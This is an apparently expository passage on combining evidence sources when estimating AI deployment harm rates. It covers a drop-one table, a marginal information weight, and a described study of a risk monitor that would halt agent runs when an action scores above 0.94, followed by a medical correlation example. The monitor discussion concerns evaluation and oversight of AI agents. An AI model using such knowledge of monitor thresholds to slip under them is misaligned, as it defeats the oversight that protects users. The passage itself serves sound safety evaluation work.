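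| Source left out | Harms per 100,000, equal exposures | Variance, equal exposures | Harms per 100,000, less exposed audit | Variance, less exposed audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 1.17 | 26 | 0.66 |
| Benchmark | 55 | 1.50 | 46 | 0.77 |
| Red-team report | 15 | 1.20 | 22 | 0.67 |
| Audit | 18 | 1.20 | 18 | 1.20 |

With equal exposures, the estimated rate depends mainly on the benchmark. Leaving it out nearly triples the estimate, so an evaluator should first check how its score was converted into a deployment rate. When the audit is less exposed, leaving out the benchmark still changes the estimate most, but leaving out the audit reduces precision most.

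Valassi and Chierici measure this loss of precision with what they call the marginal information weight:

1 − (variance with all sources / variance without this source)

For the less exposed audit it is 45%, compared with 15% for the benchmark and 2% for the red-team report. These figures are not meant to add up to 100%. Physicists had previously judged a measurement's importance by the absolute value of its weight as a share of the sum of all the absolute values. Valassi and Chierici show that this can give inconsistent answers. In their example, one measurement's importance falls from 40% to 25% when the other measurement, which combines two results, is split into those two results, although the evidence is the same.

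The drop-one test understates how much duplicate sources contribute. If two measurements are almost identical, each has a marginal information weight of about zero, because the other remains when it is left out. Leaving out both would lose a lot of information. Evaluators should therefore also leave out whole groups of sources that share a grader, a dataset or a team.

### Evidence in the pattern of results

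All of these calculations start from one estimate per source. That step can itself discard evidence, and better weights cannot bring it back.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, describe a monitor that scores the risk of each action an AI agent takes. The developer is considering a gate that would end a run as soon as a score passes 0.94, and has logs of runs without the gate. In one run, the third action scores 0.97, so the gate would have stopped the run there. If the log records that the run caused harm but not when, nobody can tell whether the gate would have prevented the harm or come too late. Collecting more logs of the same kind would not help. In tests with an agent in a sandbox, the highest harm rate that Zhao and colleagues could not rule out was up to 2.5 times as high when the timing was left out.

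*DISCERN* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a medical paper, describes an extreme case with two measurements, X₁ and X₂, of a patient who is equally likely to be in either of two disease states. Each measurement is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1 in both states. The states differ only in the correlation between the measurements, which is +0.8 in one and −0.8 in the other.

Either measurement alone is useless. Whatever its value, the probability of each state stays at one half, and a diagnosis based on it would be wrong half the time. Together they are informative, because the logarithm of the likelihood ratio in favour of the first state is

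2 × 0.8 × X₁X₂ / (1 − 0.8²) ≈ 4.4 × X₁X₂

The odds are about 85 to 1 in favour of the first state if both readings are 1, and about 85 to 1 against it if one is 1 and the other is −1. The best rule is to choose the first state when the readings have the same sign and the second when they don't. This rule is wrong about 20% of the time.

Suppose two specialists each see one measurement and report only the probability of disease that it implies. Both will report 50% for every patient, so any weighted average is also 50%. Zhu and colleagues point out that information is lost because each measurement is reduced to a probability, not because the measurements are handled separately. If the specialists had passed on their original readings, someone could still have compared the signs.
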